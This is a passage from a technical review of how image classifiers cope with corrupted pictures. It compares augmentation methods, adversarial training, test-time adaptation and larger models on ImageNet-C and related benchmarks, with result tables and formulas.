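Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, found that training on one kind of noise did help with others. They trained ResNet-18s to sort pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, and scored robustness as accuracy on disturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network scored 0.79 on salt-and-pepper noise, while one trained on Gaussian noise scored 0.98. Training on defocus blur also raised the score for motion blur, from 0.74 to 0.94.

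The strength of the noise probably explains much of the disagreement. The ordinary network in this study kept about four fifths of its accuracy under noise, so it had much less left to learn. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) also point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than they did.

Laugros and colleagues also trained networks on a set of ten disturbances, leaving out one at a time. The set contained only one kind of noise and one kind of blur. The network trained without Gaussian noise scored 0.83 on it, against 0.81 for the ordinary network. They count this as evidence that varied training helps with unseen disturbances, but the gain is very small compared with that from training on a similar kind of noise, which can raise the score to 0.98.

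### Repainted photographs

Training on the repainted photographs, Stylized-ImageNet, had lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, although they contain no noise, fog or blur filter. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) trained their own networks on a mixture of original and repainted photographs and found a drop from 80.6 to 73.3. The mCE fell by about seven points in both cases, although the starting networks differed by about four. But in the second comparison, clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%.

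### Tuned noise and learned noise

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Of the nine noise strengths they tried, the best had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where the maximum is 0.38. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%.

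Part of this gain comes from training on Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 corruptions in the test. But accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 corruptions outside the noise family, so training on noise helped with other kinds of damage.

These results look much better than those of Ford and colleagues, whose noise-trained Inception network gained only 3.7 points on the released files for Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues tested on the same compressed files, and their averages imply that accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from about 27% to 59%. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise of varying strength to every image. Rusak and colleagues also got worse results when they trained their network from scratch.

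They next replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, the generator, which learns whatever noise confuses the classifier most. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's training loss, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the classifier and the generator, $p_\phi$ is the distribution of the generator's noise, and $\epsilon$ fixes the noise's total size. The generator is trained to raise the loss and the classifier to lower it. In the first version, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, while in the second, neighbouring pixels can vary together within a three-by-three square, which allows flecks that look a little like snow.

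Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to it. Leaving out the earlier noise lowered accuracy by about two points.

Training on learned noise made the classifier much more resistant to noise. The median length of the Gaussian noise vector needed to cause an error was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after Gaussian training and 137 after training on learned noise. On ImageNet-C, however, well-tuned Gaussian noise was enough to get most of the benefit. Learned noise raised accuracy by only another 1.7 points, to 51.1%, and by just 0.6 points on the 12 corruptions other than noise.

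### AugMix

A long sequence of random edits can make a picture unrecognisable, while a single edit adds little variety. AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, gets round this by making several edited copies and blending them with the original:

1. Build three chains of random edits, each with one to three operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it sideways or posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels).
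2. Apply each chain to a separate copy of the photograph.
3. Average the three results using random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
4. Blend the average with the original, using another random weight $m$ between 0 and 1.

$$x_{\text{aug}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The program makes two such pictures from each photograph, and training rewards the network for giving the same answer to all three. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the class probabilities for the original and the two blends, the training loss is

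$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of consistency. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three sets of probabilities lie from their average $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}[p_j\,\|\,M],\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M]=\sum_{k}p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the classes. The divergence is 0 if the three answers are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, if the network is certain of a different class each time.

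AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Longer training may explain some of the improvement, since the AugMix model trained for 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number. Adding repainted photographs lowered mCE further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted images, an ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9%. Training on images altered by random chains of edits reduced this to 17.0%, blending the chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from variety in the training images.

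Hendrycks and colleagues removed from training every operation they thought overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes of brightness, contrast and colour, and used no noise or blur. Rusak and colleagues observe that overlap is hard to judge, because a posterised picture looks similar to one damaged by JPEG compression.

### DeepAugment and PixMix

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a network whose weights have been randomly changed. The network is one built to turn one image into another, for example by enlarging it or by compressing and rebuilding it. The classifier trains on the distorted copies with their original labels. The distortions can affect texture, colour and sharpness together, in combinations that people would be unlikely to design by hand. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 60.4 with DeepAugment and 53.6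 with DeepAugment and AugMix combined.

*PixMix* (2021) blends training photographs with structurally complex pictures that belong to no class. Some of these pictures are fractals, and others are feature visualisations, which are images computed to activate particular units in a network as strongly as possible. The researchers collected 4,700 feature visualisations. The program combines a photograph with these pictures by adding or multiplying pixel values, repeats this several times, and keeps the photograph's label.

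According to *MoireDB* (2025), patterns from two existing formula-generated collections work less well than fractal art and feature visualisations. But copyright protects some of the fractal art, which makes commercial use uncertain, so *MoireDB* proposes interference fringes computed from a formula instead.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50 models on clean ImageNet photographs and on the released ImageNet-C files. Rusak and colleagues measured all the rows except the two for DeepAugment, which come from multiplying its published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates. The last column lists test corruptions that the training images resemble.

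| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | Resemblance to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | None |
| Repainted photographs | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 | None obvious |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | JPEG compression, motion blur, impulse noise |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | Gaussian noise itself |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | All three kinds of noise |
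| Learned noise, 3 × 3 squares | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | Noise, snow |
| Learned noise (3 × 3) with repainting | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 | Noise, snow |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.7 | 51.8 | Unclear |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 | 57.7 | As for AugMix |

Training with Gaussian noise beats AugMix by about one point on the full test but trails it by more than three points when the noise corruptions are left out. Rankings on the full test therefore depend partly on which corruptions Hendrycks and Dietterich chose to include.

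Corruption lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 37 points and that of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix by about 18. Augmentation removes roughly half of the loss without changing the network's design. None of these studies tested people on the same pictures, so they can't show how much of the human lead is left.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is augmentation with pictures chosen to fool the network in its current state. The simplest version alters every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the loss:

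$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss changes with each pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the picture. The network then trains on $x'$ with the correct label. Because the direction of the change depends on the network's weights, the program must compute new pictures throughout training. Stronger versions repeat the step several times per picture.

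The effect of adversarial training varies greatly between corruptions. Rusak and colleagues compared the percent accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the released ImageNet-C files.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 |
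| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| All 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 |

The adversarially trained network was also about 15 points less accurate on clean photographs, which explains some of its lower accuracy on corrupted images but not its collapse on fog and contrast. That collapse fits the frequency explanation, because those two corruptions mainly disturb broad patterns of light and dark.

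Laugros and colleagues found a more even balance of gains and losses with their five groups of animals. Four kinds of adversarial training raised the score on Gaussian noise from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96, and on blur from 0.78 to between 0.91 and 0.94. Scores fell for contrast, brightness, colour changes and sideways shifts. The average over ten disturbances stayed at 0.85 or fell to 0.84.

Laugros and colleagues also tested whether training on common disturbances protects a network against adversarial attacks. Training on all ten disturbances raised a network's average score on them to 0.97, but when attackers had full access to the network, its scores were almost the same as the ordinary network's. The researchers concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common disturbances are independent.

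The evidence supports the conclusion that neither kind of training can replace the other, but "independent" is too strong a word for these results. The average stayed the same because large gains on noise and blur cancelled losses elsewhere, and a set with more kinds of noise would have shown a benefit. Rusak and colleagues also found that training on noise helped somewhat against attacks, as the geometric argument would predict. Under one weak attack, their Gaussian-trained network was 28.1% accurate, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary one.

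Adversarial training helped models handle defocus blur in one of the two studies but made them worse at it in the other. The studies used different numbers of classes, attack strengths and training procedures, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

### Measuring the overlap between training and test

A network can train on images very similar to the test corruptions even when the corruptions themselves are left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, first showed this with motion blur on CIFAR-10. None of their networks trained on blur, but some trained on overlaid copies of shifted or rotated pictures, and several shifted copies of a picture look blurred when overlaid. These networks did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes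 gained nothing.

To measure such resemblances, they used the last hidden layer of a network with ordinary training, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. If $\hat f(x)$ is the list for picture $x$, an alteration $t$ has the position

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

This is the average change that the alteration makes to the features. Two alterations are close if they change the features in similar ways, even when their programs have nothing in common. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

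$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of the method's alterations and the second term is the corruption's average position. Mintun and colleagues call $d$ the minimal sample distance. If three sampled alterations lie at distances of 9, 7 and 1 from fog, the method's distance from fog is 1.

The measure uses the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the training set contained pictures with impulse noise and pictures with motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy pictures was almost zero.

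Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, training with alterations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with rank correlations above 0.6. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, but 0.35 or below for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A larger subset is more varied as well as closer to most corruptions, so the correlations alone don't prove that closeness matters. In a further experiment that held the method fixed, the researchers sampled 100,000 alterations from AugMix and trained only on those closest to the test corruptions or only on those furthest away. Compared with ordinary AugMix, the closest alterations improved accuracy by about one point, while the furthest lowered it by about five. About 100 of the closest alterations were enough to produce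 the improvement.

### ImageNet-C-bar

Gains that depend on training images resembling the test corruptions should shrink when the corruptions are different. To measure how much, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar, written with a bar over the C. They adapted 30 new corruptions from filters and noise patterns available online, then sampled 100,000 possible test sets of ten corruptions each. They considered only sets that were about as hard for an ordinary network as ImageNet-C, since very severe corruptions would differ from ImageNet-C through severity alone. They then chose the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C. These include plasma noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric waves, and ripples like light refracted through water. The researchers fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

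The next table gives ResNet-50's error in percent, with corruptions applied in memory. AutoAugment searches for combinations of edits that improve clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to random square patches. The last column divides the improvement over the ordinary network on ImageNet-C-bar by the improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Share of the gain that survived |
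|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Repainted photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 squares | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method lost part of its advantage. AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. The percentages for learned noise and DeepAugment are less exact because Mintun and colleagues used published networks whose training settings differed from those of the ordinary network.

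Even these figures are too favorable to some methods. One of the ten new corruptions, blue noise, resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their distance measure did not detect the similarity. Blue noise accounts for nearly half of AugMix's remaining gain and 86% of the remaining gain from learned noise. With blue noise and the checkerboard excluded, the error was 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. On two corruptions that scatter sparkles over the picture, no method lowered the error by more than 2.4 points.

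The new test isn't simply harder for all robust networks, so greater difficulty doesn't explain the lost gains. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks that didn't owe their robustness mainly to augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did equally well, and one did about a point worse.

The result for repainted photographs is hard to explain by resemblance, since they look unlike any of the corruptions, yet training on them still lost two thirds of its benefit on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that repainting mostly helps with damage to fine detail, which is less common in that set.

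### Must useful training pictures resemble the test?

A defender of augmentation can reply that some overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions is unavoidable. A network learns to ignore a change by training on changes that affect its features in a similar way, so an augmentation that resembled no possible corruption would not make it more robust. On this view, Patch Gaussian's resemblance to some test corruptions is harmless, and its fault is that it covers too few.

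Much of Mintun and colleagues' evidence supports the reply. Training on simple edits can protect against more complicated corruptions that resemble them, even when only a few of the training images are similar to the corruption. Adding new kinds of alteration therefore does little harm to accuracy on familiar corruptions and may greatly improve it on others. The broad methods, AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment, kept the largest shares of their gains.

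The reply supports broad augmentation well, but it gives little reason to treat ImageNet-C scores as evidence about unforeseen damage. Mintun and colleagues compare the alterations used in training to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. By that analogy, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and researchers have been choosing methods by their scores on them. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping back a second set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose. ImageNet-C-bar is suitable until researchers start tuning their methods on it too.

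*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proposes another way to predict which methods will help, based on how many of a method's altered pictures lie close to the original photograph. This measure doesn't use any test corruptions. AugMix produces many such pictures on small-image datasets and was among the most robust methods there. A style-based method produced none and didn't improve robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements from repainted photographs on ImageNet-C.

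The training images' closeness to the originals and their resemblance to the test corruptions may both matter, since mild corruptions are themselves close to the original. The 2025 comparison covers common corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style, such as from photographs to sketches. It doesn't separate corruptions that resemble the training alterations from those that don't, so it doesn't show whether closeness to the original would have predicted the losses on ImageNet-C-bar.

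## Can a network adjust to a corruption while in use?

Augmentation requires researchers to guess in advance what kinds of damage a network will encounter. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network while it is in use, based on the unlabelled pictures it receives. For example, a camera with a dirty lens takes thousands of pictures through the same dirt, and a network can learn the dirt's effect from them without labels.

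### Statistics from clean photographs

The simplest kind of adaptation concerns batch normalisation, which most convolutional networks use to keep the values passing between layers in a steady range. Each filter produces a value $z$ at every position in the picture. Batch normalisation subtracts the filter's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

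$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of pictures. In use, it normally uses stored values estimated over the whole training set, so that its output for one picture doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

The stored mean and standard deviation are wrong for corrupted pictures. Suppose an edge filter's output has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean photographs, and lowering the contrast to 40% shrinks them to 0.8 and 0.4. Normalising with the stored values then gives a mean of $(0.8-2)/1=-1.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.4, but the later layers were trained on inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They receive shifted and compressed values even if the filter still detects every edge.

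Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with those of the incoming pictures (subscript $t$):

$$\bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

Here $w$ is the share given to the new statistics, $n$ is the number of new pictures, and the stored values count as if they came from $N$ pictures. With $N=16$ and $n=48$, the new statistics get a share of $48/64$, or three quarters. The filter's mean in the example would become $0.25\times2+0.75\times0.8=1.1$. The correction needs no labels and does not change any of the learned weights.

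It lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.0 with batches of eight pictures and to 62.2 with all 50,000 pictures of the same corruption and severity. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C after different kinds of training. The last column uses 50,000 pictures for the ordinary network and 4,096 for the others.

| Training | No adaptation | 8 pictures | Thousands of pictures |
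|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 45.2 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 58.1 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

The correction recovers about a third of the accuracy that the ordinary network loses to corruption. It also adds to the benefit of augmentation.

Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen pictures. Without the stored values ($N=0$), the network needs about eight pictures to beat its unadapted score, and it improves little after 16 to 32. Benz, Zhang and colleagues independently raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% by re-estimating the statistics from a few pictures, such as 32 (*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, 2020). When the stored values are blended in, even one picture helps, and Schneider and colleagues reached an mCE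 of 71.4 this way. One picture provides many values for estimating the statistics, because each filter produces a value at every position.

Schneider and colleagues infer that the features a network relies on are often still present in corrupted pictures. Mummadi and colleagues' experiment with frozen filters supports this inference, since they restored much of the lost accuracy just by rescaling the filters' outputs.

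The correction depends on neighbouring pictures having similar damage. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, the correction lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each picture separately, had an error of 57.3% on the shuffled set. On the usual separate sets, the adapted network did better, with an mCE of 62.2 against 72.4 for the group-normalised one. The correction did not help a ResNeXt-101 pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, and it made a larger version slightly worse.

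### Training on the network's own confidence

TENT, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced, replaces the stored statistics and then also trains the network during use. The aim of this training is to lower the entropy of the network's prediction for each picture. The Tübingen group used entropy to measure how widely a network's answers were spread over the categories, whereas TENT applies it to the class probabilities for a single picture. It is high when the network is undecided and zero when it is certain. For each batch, TENT takes these steps:

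1. Compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch.
2. Predict a class for each picture.
3. Change the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
4. Use the changed values for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues changed only these, aiming to keep the adaptation stable and efficient.

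TENT works because confident predictions are more often correct, so confidence can partly substitute for labels. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's average error was 49.9% with new normalization statistics alone and 44.0% with TENT. The lowest error that Wang and colleagues cite for robust training without adaptation is 47.4%, from training with both learned noise and repainted images.

But entropy measures certainty, not correctness. If a network gives a blurred dog a 60% probability of being a cat and 40% of being a dog, moving to 90% and 10% roughly halves the entropy and makes the mistake worse. Wang and colleagues note that for a single picture, the network could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to its first choice, so they train on whole batches to prevent this. Batches alone don't remove the danger, because a network that labels every picture "banana" with complete certainty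 still has zero entropy.

TENT can also fail when the starting network is poor. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on photographs of house numbers, and TENT raised this to 79.8%.

Several later methods are more selective. EATA trains only on predictions whose entropy is below a threshold, because training on uncertain ones can reduce accuracy (*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, 2024). Another method, SAR, favours parameter values around which the entropy changes little (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023).

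### Collapse over long runs

Early tests restored the original network before each new corruption or severity, so errors had little time to build up. Later tests joined the 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one sequence of 750,000 pictures. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) considered this too short and built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with runs of 7.5 million pictures.

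Each CCC picture has two ImageNet-C corruptions, and from picture to picture one gradually weakens while the other strengthens. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues first measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million pictures with different combinations of corruptions and severities. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in percent at three levels of difficulty.

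| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network. By this definition, six of the seven earlier methods that keep training the network collapsed on the medium and hard runs. ETA, a version of EATA without the penalty for moving away from the original weights, had shown no sign of collapse on the shorter sequence. Computing new statistics for each batch is safer because no errors carry over between batches.

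RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. It works because ETA quickly reaches its best accuracy on a new corruption, after about 12,500 pictures, and then loses accuracy more slowly than it gained it. The exact interval matters little. On the four corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals of 500 to 2,000 steps.

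In principle, a system could wait to reset itself until it detected a problem, but a good warning sign is hard to find. Press and colleagues saw the adapted parameters grow throughout training, but they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

CoTTA was supposed to avoid collapse by using two copies of the network. The student trains on the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

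$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

After 1,000 steps the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher, but after 5,000 steps they make up less than 1%. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of weights the student learned from unlabelled pictures, so it also includes the student's mistakes. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the teacher fixed in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*.

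They repeated the severity-5 sequence 20 times. An unadapted ResNet-50 is 18.0% accurate on it. With batches of 10, the fixed teacher raised CoTTA's accuracy from 3.8% to 27.6%. With batches of 64, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, because the fixed teacher also limits how far the student can improve. Without the fixed teacher, CoTTA had the highest accuracy of any method in that test, but it was only 8.3% accurate on CCC. A method's ranking can thus depend on how many pictures arrive at once and how long the test lasts.

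### Transformers and image-text models

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from the picture being processed, so they have no stored statistics to correct. Methods such as TENT can still train the scales and shifts in these layers.

Sójka and colleagues found only small gains for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer. Its accuracy rose from 39.8% to at most 43.5% with teacher-student methods, even though they used the test labels to choose the learning rate, which a deployed system could not do. A ResNeXt-50's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 42.7% under the same conditions.

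Press and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of method explains much of this. On a single pass through the same corruptions, RDumb raised a ViT's accuracy from 40.1% to about 55%. On CCC's medium runs, the ViT scored 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. Resetting does not always help, though. On the hard runs, a Swin transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

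CLIP is an image-text model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 adaptation methods on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. This version was 66.7% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs but only 25.5% accurate on ImageNet-C.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
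|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | | 25.5% |
| TPT | Tunes the text that accompanies the class names | 25.6% |
| TENT | Trains normalisation layers | 26.9% |
| TDA | Stores features of earlier pictures | 27.9% |
| SAR | Trains normalisation layers on selected predictions | 31.6% |
| DeYO | As SAR, with extra evidence from parts of the picture | 35.0% |

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports a similar 25.2% for TENT at severity 5 and finds that lowering CLIP's entropy makes it highly confident even when it is wrong.

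The methods that work best for CLIP on corrupted images train the normalisation layers using only carefully selected predictions. Huang and colleagues found that these methods helped little with other kinds of change, such as sketches, where methods that adjust the representation of each class did better. CLIP can also collapse. When they kept TPT's updates from one picture to the next instead of resetting them, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%.

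### Should benchmark scores include adaptation?

Under ImageNet-C's standard rules, a network classifies each picture without using earlier pictures to adjust to the corruption. Schneider and colleagues argue that this understates the robustness of many deployed systems, which encounter the same corruption repeatedly. A medical scanner produces the same artefacts every day, and a car's camera films sand for minutes at a time in a sandstorm. They recommend reporting the usual score alongside scores for networks that have adapted to the corruption, using batches of eight pictures and the full set.

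This is a good argument for systems with a steady source of damage, but ImageNet-C makes adaptation easier than it would be on the road. The benchmark sorts its pictures by corruption and severity, so the network receives up to 50,000 in a row with the same type and strength of damage. Tests of CLIP often keep this arrangement. For example, *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats each corruption at severity 5 as a separate stream. Correcting batch statistics still helped on CCC, where the damage changes gradually, but barely helped when the corruptions were shuffled.

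A normal test also mixes the classes, whereas a camera above a car park records mostly cars. Statistics computed from its pictures would reflect the cars as well as any fog. When Sójka and colleagues partly sorted small corrupted pictures by class, adaptation became less accurate, even with a fixed teacher.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to measure performance on unfamiliar corruptions and discouraged training on the ones it contains. TENT trains on them, though without labels. The unadapted score is therefore the better estimate of accuracy on the first foggy picture, and the adapted score is the better estimate once the fog has lasted a while. An adapted score is hard to interpret without knowing the batch size, the order of the pictures and when the network was reset.

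People can get used to a distortion too, so comparisons with them raise the same issue. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a later benchmark with more artificial distortions, used different distortions in the warm-up than in the main experiment "to avoid test-time adaptation". But in the main experiment, each participant saw one distortion for 300 pictures in a row, apart from breaks, in five blocks of 60. That is about ten times as many pictures as the batch-statistics correction needs for most of its benefit.

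Like an adapting network, the participants didn't need labels to become familiar with the distortion. A network that stays fixed during such a test may therefore be at a disadvantage. Researchers could check how much people adapt by comparing their accuracy early and late in a run, or by testing another group with the distortions shuffled.

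## Did larger models and larger training sets close the gap?

Augmentation alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 53.6. Later models scored far lower, and the best in 2025 had an mCE of 19.6. Most of them combined larger networks with training sets of many millions or even billions of images. It is harder to tell whether they also caught up with people, because ImageNet-C has no human score. The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 study that compared people with 52 models on 17 other sets of altered images.

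### Noisy Student

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, drew on a pool of 300 million photographs and ignored their labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the labelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Have the teacher label the extra photographs, unaltered.
3. Train a student network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets, while altering the pictures and randomly switching off parts of the student.
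4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

The student had to give the same answer for an altered picture as the teacher gave for the clean one. Xie and colleagues kept only photographs that a first classifier labelled with some confidence, which left 81 million distinct photographs. After three rounds, the final student was 88.4% accurate on clean photographs and 77.8% accurate on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 28.3. Corruption lowered its accuracy by less than 11 points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50.

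The extra photographs account for less than half of this improvement. On the 224-pixel version of ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 scores 76.7. The student's design, a convolutional network called EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million weights, scored 47.5 without the extra photographs and 30.0 with them. So about 29 of the 47 points came from a better network and better training on ImageNet. A ResNeXt-101 trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs scored 45.7, only slightly better than EfficientNet-L2 without the extra photographs.

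The alterations also matter. They came from RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits, including changes of brightness and contrast that ImageNet-C tests too.

### Larger networks on the same photographs

Masked autoencoders show the effect of enlarging a network without adding photographs. During pre-training, the program hides most of a picture's patches and the network learns to fill in the missing pixels. Researchers then fine-tune the network with labels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) reports the mCE for three sizes of vision transformer, all trained only on ImageNet.

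| Network | Weights | Ordinary training | Masked pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 45.8 | 51.7 |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 41.3 | 33.8 |

Making the network seven times larger gained only 4.5 points with ordinary training, but almost 18 with masked pre-training. One plausible reason is that a very large network has too little to learn from the labels of 1.3 million photographs, and much more to learn from filling in missing pixels. Masked pre-training did not help small networks with corruption. *MultiMAE* (2022) likewise lists a ViT-B with masked pre-training that has better clean accuracy than the ordinary one (83.3% against 81.8%) but a worse mCE (51.6 against 49.7).

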